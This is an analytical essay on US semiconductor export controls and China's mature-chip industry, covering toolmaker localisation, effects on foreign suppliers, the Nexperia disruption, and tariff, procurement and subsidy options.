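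The critics' best evidence is that the controls gave Chinese buyers a reason to try domestic chips just as the new factories needed orders. Beijing had probably paid for most of the factories already, but it had not persuaded Chinese companies to prefer their products. The added demand may have made some capacity profitable that would otherwise have stood idle or run at a loss. It will be easier to judge how much of SMIC's and Hua Hong's success comes from this and how much from the AI boom when the boom ends and foreign suppliers have chips to spare again.

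## Judging the effect on toolmakers in China and abroad

China's share of mature chips grew at about the same pace after October 2022 as before, but between 2021 and 2025 Chinese toolmakers roughly doubled their share of what chipmakers in China spend on machines. The controls gave those chipmakers a new reason to buy Chinese machines, so the argument that the controls backfired is strongest for toolmakers.

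### How a ban protects the industry it targets

Governments often use tariffs to protect young industries. A tariff makes imported machines more expensive, so some buyers choose domestic ones instead. An export ban has the same effect, but more strongly, because a Chinese factory under the ban can't buy the American machine at any price.

Most of China's mature factories are not under such a ban and can still buy foreign tools at the usual price. But a chipmaking machine needs spare parts and service for many years, and a new rule could stop both. The owner of a mature factory therefore has to weigh a certain cost now against a possible loss later, and should switch to a domestic tool if

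c < p × L

Here c is the extra cost of the domestic tool, including wafers spoiled by a less reliable machine and the months engineers spend testing it. The chance of being cut off from the foreign supplier is p, and L is the loss if that happens, mainly from idle production lines. If c is $2 million and L is $30 million, the owner should switch once p exceeds 2 ÷ 30, or about 7%.

That is the risk over the machine's whole life, so for a machine that runs for ten years, 0.7% a year is enough. A manager at a 28 nm factory who saw Washington tighten its rules in 2022, 2023 and 2024 could easily expect a higher risk. A rule that covers only advanced production can therefore change what mature factories buy, if their owners think it will widen.

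They have further reason to worry about American suppliers. Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that US companies affected by export controls also cut ties with Chinese customers the controls did not target. It suggests that the controls alerted these companies to the possibility of future ones, or that the companies feared other Chinese customers would pass the goods on.

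Owners can also protect themselves by stocking up on spare parts, which lowers L, or by buying from Japan instead of the United States, which may lower p. Some want to keep American machines but reduce the legal risk. Gregory Allen of CSIS heard from people in the industry that Chinese customers were requiring toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and remove all US citizens from their supply chains.

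Unlike a tariff on finished machines, which leaves domestic toolmakers free to import parts, the American controls also restrict the components and expertise that Chinese toolmakers can buy. This makes their machines worse or more expensive, which raises c. The restrictions also mean that a Chinese supplier may fail to deliver, so p should be the difference between the two suppliers' risks. Albertson and colleagues found large revenue losses among companies on the Entity List, in a sample drawn from many industries. A Chinese toolmaker gains from the controls only if the new orders are worth more than the lost parts and expertise.

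### What toolmakers learn from their customers

Orders bring a toolmaker experience as well as revenue. Some faults in an etching machine appear only after it has processed thousands of wafers in a working factory. Engineers from the factory and the toolmaker then find the cause, adjust the process and change the next machine. Economists call this learning by doing. A toolmaker without customers can't do much of it, however large its research budget.

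Learning can make the effects of a temporary fear of controls permanent. The example below uses invented numbers. A foreign machine costs the factory $10 million in total. A Chinese one costs $12 million at first, including spoiled wafers and testing, and that cost falls by 10% each time the number of Chinese machines in use doubles. L is still $30 million.

| Chinese machines in use | Total cost of a Chinese machine | Extra cost (c) | Risk of a cut-off at which an owner switches |
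|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $12.0 million | $2.0 million | 6.7% |
| 200 | $10.8 million | $0.8 million | 2.7% |
| 400 | $9.7 million | none | 0% |

Once 400 machines are in use, owners would choose the Chinese machine even if Washington lifted every control. In practice, foreign toolmakers also improve, so the gap may close more slowly or not at all.

The best historical evidence on this effect comes from cotton. During the Napoleonic Wars (1803 to 1815), France tried to keep British goods out of continental Europe. The blockade leaked, but smugglers and merchants had to use longer routes, which made northern France much harder to reach from London and changed little for the south. Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used this difference to test the infant-industry argument, the idea that temporary protection can make a young industry competitive. Because the blockade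 wasn't designed to help cotton spinners, she avoided the common problem that governments may protect industries that would have succeeded anyway.

France started far behind Britain, with about 900 spinning jennies in 1790 against Britain's 18,000. At the start of the blockade, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much as British yarn. Juhász traced the trade routes using a British shipping newspaper and counted spindles in handwritten French surveys. Regions that gained more protection added much more mechanised spinning. Each extra spindle that a region had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. In the version published in 2018, she found that these regions also had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, "but not later".

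The Napoleonic blockade made the French cotton industry grow, but it did not make French spinners as productive as British ones. France kept its ban on British textiles until 1860, according to the blog post *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* (Pseudoerasmus, 2016). In the late 1850s, a French cotton spinner still produced only about 40% as much as a British one. French yarn and cloth cost about 25% more, although wages were more than a third lower. Decades of protection may even have helped keep the industry backward.

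Britain also had export controls, which prohibited the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. French manufacturers got hold of blueprints and hired some English and Irish engineers, but lacked much of the practical knowledge that comes with machines and experienced staff. Chinese toolmakers are in a similar position, with a protected market and restricted access to foreign help. Their task is much harder, though, since a spinning jenny cost only about seven weeks of a spinner's wages. The French case makes it plausible that Chinese toolmakers will keep much of the home market they have gained, but it gives little reason to expect them to catch up with ASML or Applied Materials.

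### Why the localisation figures disagree

Figures for Chinese toolmakers' share of China's tool market in 2025 range from 21% to 35%. The highest is from Wang (2026), *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. CSIS uses the 35% figure as evidence that the controls backfired, comparing it with 10 to 15% before they tightened.

Most of the disagreement over Chinese tools' share comes from whether machines or spending are counted. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), a Korean news article, cites a Chinese research firm's finding that Chinese tools made up 35% of the machines installed but only 23% of the money spent on new ones. Another firm, MIR, puts their share of spending on wafer-processing machines at 21%, according to *国产化率四年翻倍* (凤凰网, 2026), which reports on a Nikkei article.

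| Source | Earlier share | Later share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Select Committee on the CCP | 6% (2020) | 14% (2023) | Share of the home market |
| CSIS, 2024 paper | – | 9.6% (2023) | Value of tools bought in China |
| Bernstein, cited in the same paper | – | 15% (2023) | Share of the home market |
| MIR, cited by 凤凰网 | 10% (2021) | 21% (2025) | Money spent on wafer-processing tools |
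| Research firm cited by 이 | – | 23% (2025) | Money spent on new tools |
| CSIS, 2026 study, and Wang | 25% (2024) | 35% (2025) | Machines installed, according to Wang |

Both figures can be right if Chinese machines are cheaper. If they make up 35% of machines and 23% of spending, the average Chinese machine costs about 55% as much as the average foreign one. That is plausible, because Chinese companies sell few of the most expensive kinds.

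The 25% and 35% figures more likely cover the machines that Chinese factories installed in each year than all the machines in those factories, though the 35% has been described as a share of the total. Even if factories had added 20% to their stock of machines in 2025, about 85% of the new ones would have had to be Chinese to lift the share of the total from 25% to 35%, which is hard to believe.

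The committee's estimate that Chinese toolmakers had 14% of their home market in 2023 is also doubtful. The committee puts their share of the world market that year at 3.2%. Both numbers can be right only if China bought less than a quarter of the world's tools, but CSIS's figures imply that it bought a third. The lower estimate of 9.6% fits those figures better.

The rise CSIS reports, from 10 or 15% to 35%, therefore seems to mix shares of spending with a share of machines, which exaggerates the change. MIR's series is the safest guide because it uses one measure throughout. It shows a doubling in four years, which is still fast. The series starts before the October 2022 rule, so the rule can't explain the earliest gains.

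CSIS also says the 35% beats the 30% target in Made in China 2025. The government's roadmap set that target for 20 to 14 nm tools, but CSIS thinks the recent gains mostly reflect mature production. For 90 to 32 nm tools, the roadmap's target was 50% by 2020.

### Strong in etching, weak in lithography

Chinese toolmakers' market share varies widely by type of tool. By MIR's count, their share of spending on etching tools in China rose from 10% in 2021 to 37% in 2025, while their share for cleaning tools rose from 23% to 30%. Naura reportedly supplies 60% of the furnaces that SMIC uses for oxidation and diffusion at 28 nm.

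*Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives shares of the world market for 2025:

- machines that polish wafers flat: 12.6%
- etching and cleaning: 10.2%
- deposition: 9.8%
- lithography: 0.2%

These shares look small partly because Chinese toolmakers sell mainly at home. China buys about 37% of the world's tools, so 10.2% of the world market for etching and cleaning would be roughly 28% of the Chinese market. That is somewhat below MIR's figures, but the conversion is rough because China's share of purchases varies by type of tool.

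The formula helps explain the pattern. A Chinese cleaning machine may reduce a factory's output only slightly, so even a small risk of a cut-off justifies buying it. In 2025 there were almost no Chinese lithography machines to buy. If the only alternative can't print the chip, c is larger than L, and the owner will keep buying from ASML even if a ban looks certain. A Chinese company has since begun mass production of an immersion scanner, so the 0.2% may rise, but only after years of testing in factories.

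Chinese toolmakers are also weak in areas other than lithography. Yole Group, a market research firm, finds that they have a small share in measurement and inspection, in tools that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating, and in ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. Their position in implanters may be improving, since CSET found that China's share of the world market rose by 2.8 percentage points in 2025, its largest gain that year.

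### The reported 50% rule

In December 2025 Reuters reported that the Chinese government was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of their equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. Beijing had not published any such rule. According to the version of the story in GDN Online, three people familiar with the matter said that officials had told companies about the requirement in recent months, when the companies applied to build or expand a factory. The companies had to prove through their purchasing tenders that they complied.

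Daily Sabah's *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025) and other articles repeat the Reuters story, so they don't independently confirm it. The rule is plausible, but its strictness is unclear. Tom's Hardware's *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools* notes that officials grant waivers to advanced factories and that China can't make enough lithography machines.

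Buying half of a new factory's equipment from Chinese companies is a demanding target if officials measure it by cost. If lithography takes a quarter of the equipment budget and all of that money goes abroad, two thirds of the remaining budget would have to go to Chinese companies. If officials count machines instead, many factories may already be close to the target.

The rule complicates the case against the controls. A chipmaker that needs Beijing's permission to expand has to buy Chinese tools whatever it thinks about the risk of an American ban, so any rise in the Chinese share from late 2025 reflects Beijing's orders as well as buyers' fear. The rule also suggests that fear of the controls was not enough to make chipmakers switch on their own. American policy may still have contributed, since Reuters reported that the push for self-reliance sped up after Washington tightened its restrictions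 in 2023.

Because of the waivers, the rule mainly affects factories that make older types of chips, so foreign toolmakers may lose sales fastest in the part of the market that the US did not restrict.

### YMTC after 2022

The flash-memory maker YMTC is the closest test of broad controls on a commodity product. The October 2022 rule restricted the tools and American help the company could get for advanced production, and that December BIS added YMTC to the Entity List.

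The controls hurt YMTC severely at first, and it reportedly laid off 10% of its workforce, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. State-backed investors then put about $7 billion into the company, but Rhodium Group warned in 2023 that funding could be of little help in replacing American tools and software. Allen also lists flash memory as a field where American controls reversed Chinese progress, at least for a time.

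YMTC survived, and it could still get some foreign machines. It was among the 30 largest Chinese customers of each of the five big foreign toolmakers between 2022 and 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Some of those purchases came before the restrictions, and Dutch and Japanese companies could sell it more than American ones could.

By November 2026, YMTC was aiming for 70% domestic tools (Li 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*). It still depended on foreign equipment for its advanced memory, but its target was far above the national average. This suggests that the controls helped Chinese toolmakers most where they restricted a customer most severely. For a company already on the Entity List, p is close to 100% for American tools, so it will accept almost any Chinese machine that works.

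YMTC's example may not apply to other products. Flash makers increase storage mainly by stacking more layers, which depends heavily on etching and deposition, where Chinese suppliers are strongest. Logic chipmakers depend more on lithography. YMTC also began replacing American technology in 2019, so it had a head start, and few companies can count on a $7 billion rescue.

Whether the controls worked depends on the aim and the date. In 2023 they looked like a success for anyone who wanted to slow YMTC, a Chinese rival of Samsung and Micron. By 2026 they had also helped to make YMTC a large and committed customer for Chinese toolmakers. Nobody knows how much YMTC would have bought from them without the controls, but it is unlikely to have set a 70% target for Chinese tools if it had been free to buy the best machines.

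### The claim that Beijing had already reached its limit

Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing was already doing all it could for its toolmakers. Naura alone received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Allen found that research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast after 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the 2022 controls had caused a boom, research spending should have grown faster afterward. He suggests that the measures against Chinese companies between 2018 and 2020 had already raised the desire for domestic tools, and that the ability to absorb more investment was "already nearly maxed out" by 2022. The House committee uses a similar argument to support much broader restrictions.

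Allen admits that Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling foreign machines, which may have reduced their orders from domestic suppliers for a few years and could also explain the figures. His data also end before the Chinese share rose quickly in 2025. The committee's own report describes how the state-owned toolmaker SiCarrier recently raised $2.8 billion for a quarter of one subsidiary, which is evidence against a firm limit.

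Reports from 2026 give the reply some support. Li (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*, says that component shortages could delay deliveries, so extra demand does not immediately lead to extra machines. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, reports that nine of ten listed toolmakers increased revenue by 13.9% to 49.1% in the first half of the year, but most did not increase their gross margins.

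China may also have too many toolmakers. Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026) reports that dozens of companies make similar machines. Industry insiders told the Chinese news service that foreign restrictions had sped up the growth of Chinese toolmaking but left the market overcrowded. This slows learning, because each company gets fewer orders and less experience.

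The reply is stronger against the claim that the controls brought in state money than against the claim that they changed what customers buy, because Chinese toolmakers had plenty of money before 2022 but chipmakers were reluctant to try their machines. The controls probably did help Chinese toolmakers grow faster, especially in etching, deposition and cleaning, although the available figures don't show how much of this came from fear of American rules and how much from Beijing's pressure on buyers.

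### Foreign toolmakers' lost sales

For several years the controls did not seem to hurt foreign toolmakers. The revenue of the three large American ones grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate. But Chinese customers were buying early, and some of the machines were probably not yet installed. In July 2024 ASML's chief executive predicted that Chinese orders would fall while customers put the machines they had bought into use.

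The fall in sales to China appeared first in Japan, where five large toolmakers sold 12% less to China in the year to March 2026, the first drop on record, according to 凤凰网. The three that make wafer-processing tools sold 20% less. China's total spending on tools was almost unchanged in 2025, at $49.3 billion, and its imports reached a record, according to Silverado (2026), a Washington think tank. The Japanese companies therefore lost market share. Some of the decline may have come from the end of early buying, but competition from Chinese toolmakers clearly played a part.

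CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024) argues that unusually broad American rules "turbocharged" China's effort to remove American tools, because customers came to see American companies as unreliable. Toolmakers later told CSIS that their sales in China were still growing, but much more slowly than they would have without that effort. The toolmakers have an interest in saying so, and outsiders can't check what they would have sold.

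The controls also moved some manufacturing out of the United States, though the companies kept the revenue. In 2016 the three big American toolmakers' sales to China were about 1.1 times American exports of such tools to China. By 2024 they were 3.1 times as large, which means that the companies were shipping most of the machines they sold to China from other countries. People in the industry told CSIS that the companies originally did this largely to avoid American rules legally. KLA and Applied Materials have expanded in Singapore, and Lam Research has its largest factory in Malaysia.

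### Foreign suppliers' research

The main concern about lost sales is that they could reduce research. Two studies seem to disagree about this, though they measure different things.

Economists at the New York Fed studied US export controls since 1997 across all industries. Affected American suppliers lost $130 billion in market value, along with profits, jobs and bank loans, according to the think tank CEPA. Liberty Street Economics reports that over the next three years, these suppliers did not replace their Chinese customers with new ones at home or in allied countries. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* applies these results to chip companies and warns of both direct and indirect losses.

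CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined 30 chip companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, including makers of tools. Its author, Andreas Schumacher, read what each company had told investors and sorted them by whether the controls had affected them. He then compared their research spending in the two years before and after each round:

| Controls | Rise in research spending, affected companies | Rise in research spending, other companies |
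|---|---|---|
| Huawei's listing, May 2019 | about 30% | about 30% |
| October 2022 rule | 68% | 27% |

No company told investors that the controls had reduced its innovation. After Huawei's listing, patent filings rose by 21% at affected companies and 12% at the others. It was too early to count patent filings after the 2022 rule, because authorities publish them only after 18 months.

The 68% doesn't show that export controls encourage research. The companies affected by the 2022 rule sold advanced AI chips or the tools to make them, and demand for both soared after ChatGPT's release. Schumacher gives this as one likely explanation, along with government subsidies. He also chose companies that were in the index in September 2024, which left out any that had done badly enough to drop out. The study shows that research still grew during a boom with the controls in place, but not how much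 faster it would have grown without them.

Both studies can be right, because market value reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, while research spending reflects what it can afford now. A toolmaker can lose much of its expected future business in China and still increase its research budget because AI companies are building factories elsewhere.

Full decoupling would cost far more than the present controls. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion of chip sales in the first year. Companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain $62 billion between them, and mainland Chinese companies would gain only $9 billion. The estimate leaves out chipmaking tools, and a single year is too short to include much learning by Chinese firms.

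Foreign companies received about 77% of Chinese spending on new chipmaking tools in 2025. If Beijing's rule cut that share to 50%, they would lose about a third of their sales in China. The five big toolmakers got 39% of their revenue from China in 2024, so by a rough calculation they would lose about 14% of their total revenue. Their research budgets would shrink by the same proportion if they kept spending a fixed share of revenue on research. ASML, whose share of revenue from China has since fallen to around 20%, would lose about 7%. Growth from an AI boom can mask losses of this size, but they would hurt the companies in a downturn.

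Toolmakers' own executives have played down the danger. ASML's former chief executive Peter Wennink said that if China were excluded from growth, "the fabs would be built somewhere else." The world needs a certain number of chips, so a factory that can't open in Shanghai may open in Taiwan or Arizona and buy the same machines. This argument is good for advanced factories, which China can't equip without foreign tools, but much weaker for mature ones. If a 28 nm factory opens in Shanghai with etching machines from Naura, it meets demand for those chips, and nobody needs to build another elsewhere with machines from Lam Research.

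## Dealing with dependence on Chinese mature chips

Chinese factories made almost a third of the world's mature chips in 2023, and their share is still rising. Whatever the controls contributed to that growth, American officials worry that cheap Chinese chips could drive other makers out of the market, that Beijing could withhold supplies in a dispute, and that someone could tamper with chips or put them in weapons. These dangers concern different companies and different kinds of chip, so a measure that reduces one may not reduce another.

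### Cheap chips and rival factories

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which handles trade disputes, made the official case about prices in its *Notice of Action* (2025), after a year-long investigation. It counted more than 100 Chinese industrial plans covering chips over 25 years. China's last published market-share targets were 56% of international chip sales and 80% of sales at home, which it could reach only by taking customers from foreign companies. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, told the investigators that China had used the same approach in steel, solar panels and batteries, and that excess capacity and dumping had followed.

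There is less evidence that other chipmakers have shrunk. According to other figures from SIA (2025), China's mature capacity grew from 1.2 million to 3.0 million wafers a month between 2015 and 2023, while the world's grew from 6 million to 8.5 million. Capacity outside China therefore grew too, from 4.8 million to 5.5 million, or about 15%. Rhodium Group found in 2024 that SMIC and Hua Hong were using about the same share of their capacity as the world average, so the data did not prove a glut. But some Taiwanese companies were reportedly abandoning certain kinds of chip because of Chinese prices.

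The price advantage of Chinese foundries seems moderate. BIS surveyed 22 companies that supply chips in the United States for its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, published in December 2024. Where the companies could compare prices, 72% of wafers were cheaper in China, and the median Chinese price was 10% lower. Even 10% can matter to a foundry with thin margins. Low prices are also a general problem for mature nodes. Rhodium Group estimates that a mature wafer brings in a few hundred dollars, compared with $20,000 to $50,000 for a wafer of the most advanced chips. Whatever China does, a company that can make both mature and advanced chips has good reason to invest in advanced ones.

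Makers of simple chips are the most exposed to Chinese competition. A power or analogue chip usually runs no software, so a customer can replace it with a cheaper one fairly easily. To replace a microcontroller, the customer has to rewrite and retest its program. Customers benefit from low prices, so Rhodium expected carmakers to oppose restrictions that some chipmakers would welcome.

Foundry capacity for mature chips has been tight in 2026, because the AI boom has filled the foundries while TSMC and Samsung give up some of their older production. Without Chinese factories, buyers would have even fewer suppliers. This makes it hard to argue that a Chinese glut is destroying competitors now, though a glut could return when demand falls. A cut-off of Chinese chips would also be more dangerous now, because other foundries have little spare capacity to replace them.

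### A few chips in most products

BIS also surveyed 97 companies that build chips into their products, including makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices. They had almost $3 trillion in annual revenue and used about $111 billion worth of chips. Of these companies, 44% could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries, and only 17% could rule it out.

From the answers it did get, BIS estimated that Chinese-owned foundries had made 2.8% of the chips in these products by number and 1.3% by value (about $1.4 billion). Yet products that contained or probably contained at least one such chip made up 66% of the companies' sales.

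Both results can be true because modern products contain so many chips. If each chip has a 2.8% chance of coming from a Chinese foundry, a product with 40 chips has about a two-in-three chance of containing at least one Chinese chip. The average car in the survey had more than 1,700 chips, so at that rate it would contain almost 50 Chinese ones.

The estimate depends heavily on the answers of three large companies, which accounted for 80% of the Chinese chips that BIS identified. It is also two years old, and Chinese capacity has grown since then. But companies that knew their supply chains well gave figures similar to those of companies that knew them poorly, which makes it less likely that BIS missed a very large number of Chinese chips.

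Even such a small share matters, because a factory can't finish a car with one chip missing. The chip suppliers in the other survey said that no other foundry was available for 31% of the chips that foundries in China made for them. They already used a second foundry for another 41%. If the 31% also applied to the Chinese chips in an average car, about 15 of its 1,700 chips would have no other source. This is a rough guess that combines two surveys. A supplier with enough time and money could redesign many of those chips for another foundry, but not in a few weeks, because carmakers' approval process is long.

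### Nexperia

In October 2025, a disruption in supplies from Nexperia, Wingtech's Dutch subsidiary, showed carmakers how much harm losing ordinary chips could do. Nexperia makes diodes and transistors that often cost only a few cents. It made most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester but sent about 70% of its European-made chips to Dongguan in southern China for packaging.

On 30 September, the day BIS published its affiliates rule, the Dutch government invoked a 1952 law that let it block decisions by Nexperia's management. It said it feared the company's technology and production would leave Europe. On 4 October, China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting their products.

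Carmakers had small stocks and could not easily put other companies' parts into cars they had already approved. Honda stopped production at its factory in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October and cut output in the United States and Canada. After Trump and Xi met two days later, Beijing began to allow exports for civilian use, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order. Supplies remained unreliable because Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan.

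The dispute confirms that China can stop foreign factories by withholding very cheap parts. But Beijing was responding to a Dutch intervention, and it controlled the supply through a packaging plant in China. BIS had defined a chip's manufacturer as the company that processes the wafer, so its survey would not have counted Nexperia's European wafers as Chinese. A company that avoided chips from SMIC and Hua Hong could still have run out of Nexperia's transistors.

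China's controls on metals also indicate how Beijing might use such power. In August 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. Rhodium found that by the following spring shipments to most countries were recovering, while those to the United States and the Netherlands were still at zero. Beijing can therefore target particular countries, at least with raw materials.

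Cutting off supply would be harder with chips. BIS found that American or European companies had designed nearly all the Chinese-made chips in the surveyed products. Chinese foundries could refuse those companies' orders, but many of the chips go into goods that other companies assemble in China for export. Foundries would also lose customers who might never return. Beijing may accept these losses in a serious crisis, such as one over Taiwan, but they make a cut-off less attractive in an ordinary trade dispute.

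### Tampering and weapons

A foundry or packaging plant could in theory alter a chip so that it leaks data or fails on command. BIS and Rhodium Group both mention such risks, but neither cites a case involving a mature chip. Hackers also have easier methods that don't require a Chinese-made chip. Rhodium describes how Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, used stolen passwords and devices such as routers to enter American power, water and telecoms networks. In some cases it went unnoticed for five years.

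The danger depends on what the chip does. An altered microcontroller in a car's internet connection could give an attacker access to the car, whereas a diode in a seat heater can do little except fail. Chips that run software are therefore the main security concern, though simple chips are the most exposed to price competition.

Chinese chips in weapons may be a bigger problem for supply than for secrecy. BIS expected most of the defence products in its survey to contain at least one chip from a Chinese-owned foundry. The companies could name the foundry for only 23% of those products, so the Pentagon might not know which weapons a cut-off in supply would affect.

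Chinese mature chips can also go into Chinese weapons. Preventing this is closer to the aims BIS stated in 2022, but slower growth in mature capacity would probably make little difference to the Chinese military. Armed forces need few chips compared with carmakers, and Chinese factories could supply many of those military chips long before the recent expansion.

### A new tariff of zero

The Biden administration opened the USTR investigation on 23 December 2024 under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. Exactly a year later, the Trump administration set the new tariff on Chinese chips at 0%. It will rise on 23 June 2027 to a rate that USTR must announce at least 30 days earlier. The new rate will be added to a separate tariff on Chinese chips, which began at 25% in 2018 and is now 50%.

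The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?* points out that leaving the tariff rate open lets the president adjust it to the state of the trade truce. USTR can also change the timetable, according to Mondaq's *USTR Schedules Additional Section 301 Tariffs on Chinese Semiconductors*. The measure is mainly a threat for now, but it may still influence a company choosing a foundry for a product it will sell in 2028.

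Even a high tariff would miss most Chinese chips, because most chips enter the United States inside other products. USTR's list contains eighteen tariff categories, which cover bare chips, their parts, and silicon and wafers. If a Chinese microcontroller arrives loose, the importer pays the tariff, but if a factory in Vietnam first solders it into a washing machine, this tariff does not apply. US customs has also generally treated a chip as coming from the country where it was packaged, so a chip made in Shanghai and packaged in Malaysia can count as Malaysian.

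A tariff on the chips inside finished goods would close that gap, but it might not change what companies buy. If Chinese foundries made 1.3% of the $330 worth of chips in a conventional car, a 50% tariff on the Chinese chips would add about $2 to the car's cost. Few carmakers would spend months testing new parts to save $2 per car. The government could tax the whole product instead, but then a carmaker would have to prove where 1,700 chips came from, which many companies can't do. USTR investigated Chinese chips inside products for critical industries but left those products out of its tariff.

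Washington could also use Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. The Commerce Department's investigation included mature chips, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*. But the tariff President Trump imposed in January 2026 covers only a narrow set of advanced chips and products containing them, as White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) explains. H200s on their way to China are subject to this tariff.

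The president reserved the power to extend the tariff to chipmaking tools and products containing chips, according to Stan (2026), *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. In September 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. The broad tariff could also apply to servers, laptops and gaming consoles, according to Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops*. But if the rate is the same for every country, the tariff will give companies little reason to buy from Taiwan instead of China.

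The newest tariff proposal also exempts chips. In November 2026, USTR (2026) found that 14 economies, including China, had unfair excess capacity in manufacturing. The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that China faces additional duties. The Korean news article *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* (안, 2026) reports that chips are exempt because they fall under Section 232, and that IT devices are exempt too.

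### Federal purchases

In Section 5949 of the defence act for the 2023 fiscal year, Congress instead barred federal agencies from buying electronic products or services that include chips from SMIC, CXMT, YMTC or their affiliates. The ban starts on 23 December 2027. For critical systems, it also covers suppliers' electronic products that use such chips. The government can add other companies that it links to the Chinese state.

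The council that writes federal purchasing rules published its proposal in February 2026 and took comments until 20 April, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) would not require agencies to remove chips from equipment they already own, and would let them keep buying spare parts containing these chips for equipment they acquired before the deadline. Since weapons stay in service for decades, some Chinese chips will remain in them for a long time.

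Unlike a tariff, the ban applies no matter how little the chip costs or where the product was assembled. It may also affect goods the government never buys. BIS found that only 10% of the surveyed companies' product sales went to government supply chains, but 72% of their products had some government use. A company that sells the same router to an agency and a bank will often prefer to redesign it once rather than make two versions. The law firm Wiley warns in *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* that compliance may require such redesigns.

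However, the ban does not name Nexperia or Hua Hong. Hua Hong and SMIC together made 78% of the chips that the surveyed American suppliers bought from Chinese-owned foundries. The ban will also be hard to enforce while so many companies don't know which foundry made their chips.

A January 2025 Commerce Department rule for cars is better suited to preventing tampering. Starting with model year 2030, it bans hardware with links to China or Russia from the systems that connect cars to outside networks. The rule covers parts that an attacker could use, but not parts such as seat motors.

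### Paying for other factories

A ban on Chinese chips helps only if other suppliers can replace them. The CHIPS Act set aside at least $2 billion for mature production, and Rhodium Group estimated that up to $10 billion of the act's $39 billion in manufacturing grants could go to such production. In 2024 the firm counted more than $1.7 billion in awards to companies committed to making mature chips. In July 2025 Congress also raised the tax credit for new chip factories from 25% to 35%, but companies have to start construction by the end of 2026 to qualify.

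Ten billion dollars would pay for roughly one factory like SMIC's project in Shanghai, or help fund several, since grants usually cover only part of a factory's cost. China's planned expansion is equivalent to about eighteen Shanghai projects, but the United States does not need to match that to reduce its risk. The surveyed companies used only about $1.4 billion worth of chips from Chinese-owned foundries, and having other sources for the chips that are hardest to replace would be enough.

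Finding customers may be harder than building factories. Some chip suppliers told BIS that they could not find a foundry outside China that would take their orders, partly because the orders paid too little. Others were waiting to see whether customers who asked for secure supplies would commit to buying them. A subsidized factory will struggle in the next downturn if its customers go back to the cheapest supplier. The government could guarantee orders, for example by buying a reserve of common chips, and Rhodium suggests tax incentives for companies that keep their own reserves.

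### Restricting tools or imports

Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, argued in November 2023 that export controls should have covered mature chips as well. In Export Compliance Daily's *US Is Late to Export Controls for Legacy Chips*, she called the United States "so late in the export control game". She said that sales of mature chips pay for the development of advanced ones, so Chinese overcapacity could weaken even TSMC. Because the United States was starting late, she thought small, carefully limited steps would not be enough.

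Nikakhtar called for licences on mature chips, but restricting their sale to China would give Chinese foundries more customers. Controls on the tools for making mature chips would do more to slow the foundries' growth, so the case for them is strong if the aim is to limit capacity. If the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had restricted tool sales to China's mature-chip factories in 2022, most of the new factories could not have opened on time, because Chinese toolmakers were still too small to equip them. Those toolmakers have since grown, so the same restrictions would achieve less now, except in lithography.

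Hogan (2023), in *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China's Chip Progress*, agrees that dependence on Chinese mature chips is a serious threat but doubts that export controls are the answer. American technology is easier to replace in less advanced production, so China can buy from other countries while American companies lose revenue. Rhodium Group calls export controls a "messier option" for mature chips because Washington already struggles to get its partners to agree on controls for advanced chips. Export controls also don't stop American companies from buying from Chinese foundries. American chip designers still use SMIC, even though it is on the Entity List.

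| Measure | Against low Chinese prices | Against a cut-off | Against tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff on bare chips | Very little | Very little | Very little |
| Tariff on chips inside goods | Some help, in the American market only | Some help, if importers can trace the chips | Little |
| Federal purchase ban | Little | Helps agencies and their suppliers | Helps in government systems |
| Subsidies for other factories | Keep some competitors in business | Help after several years | Help only if buyers switch |
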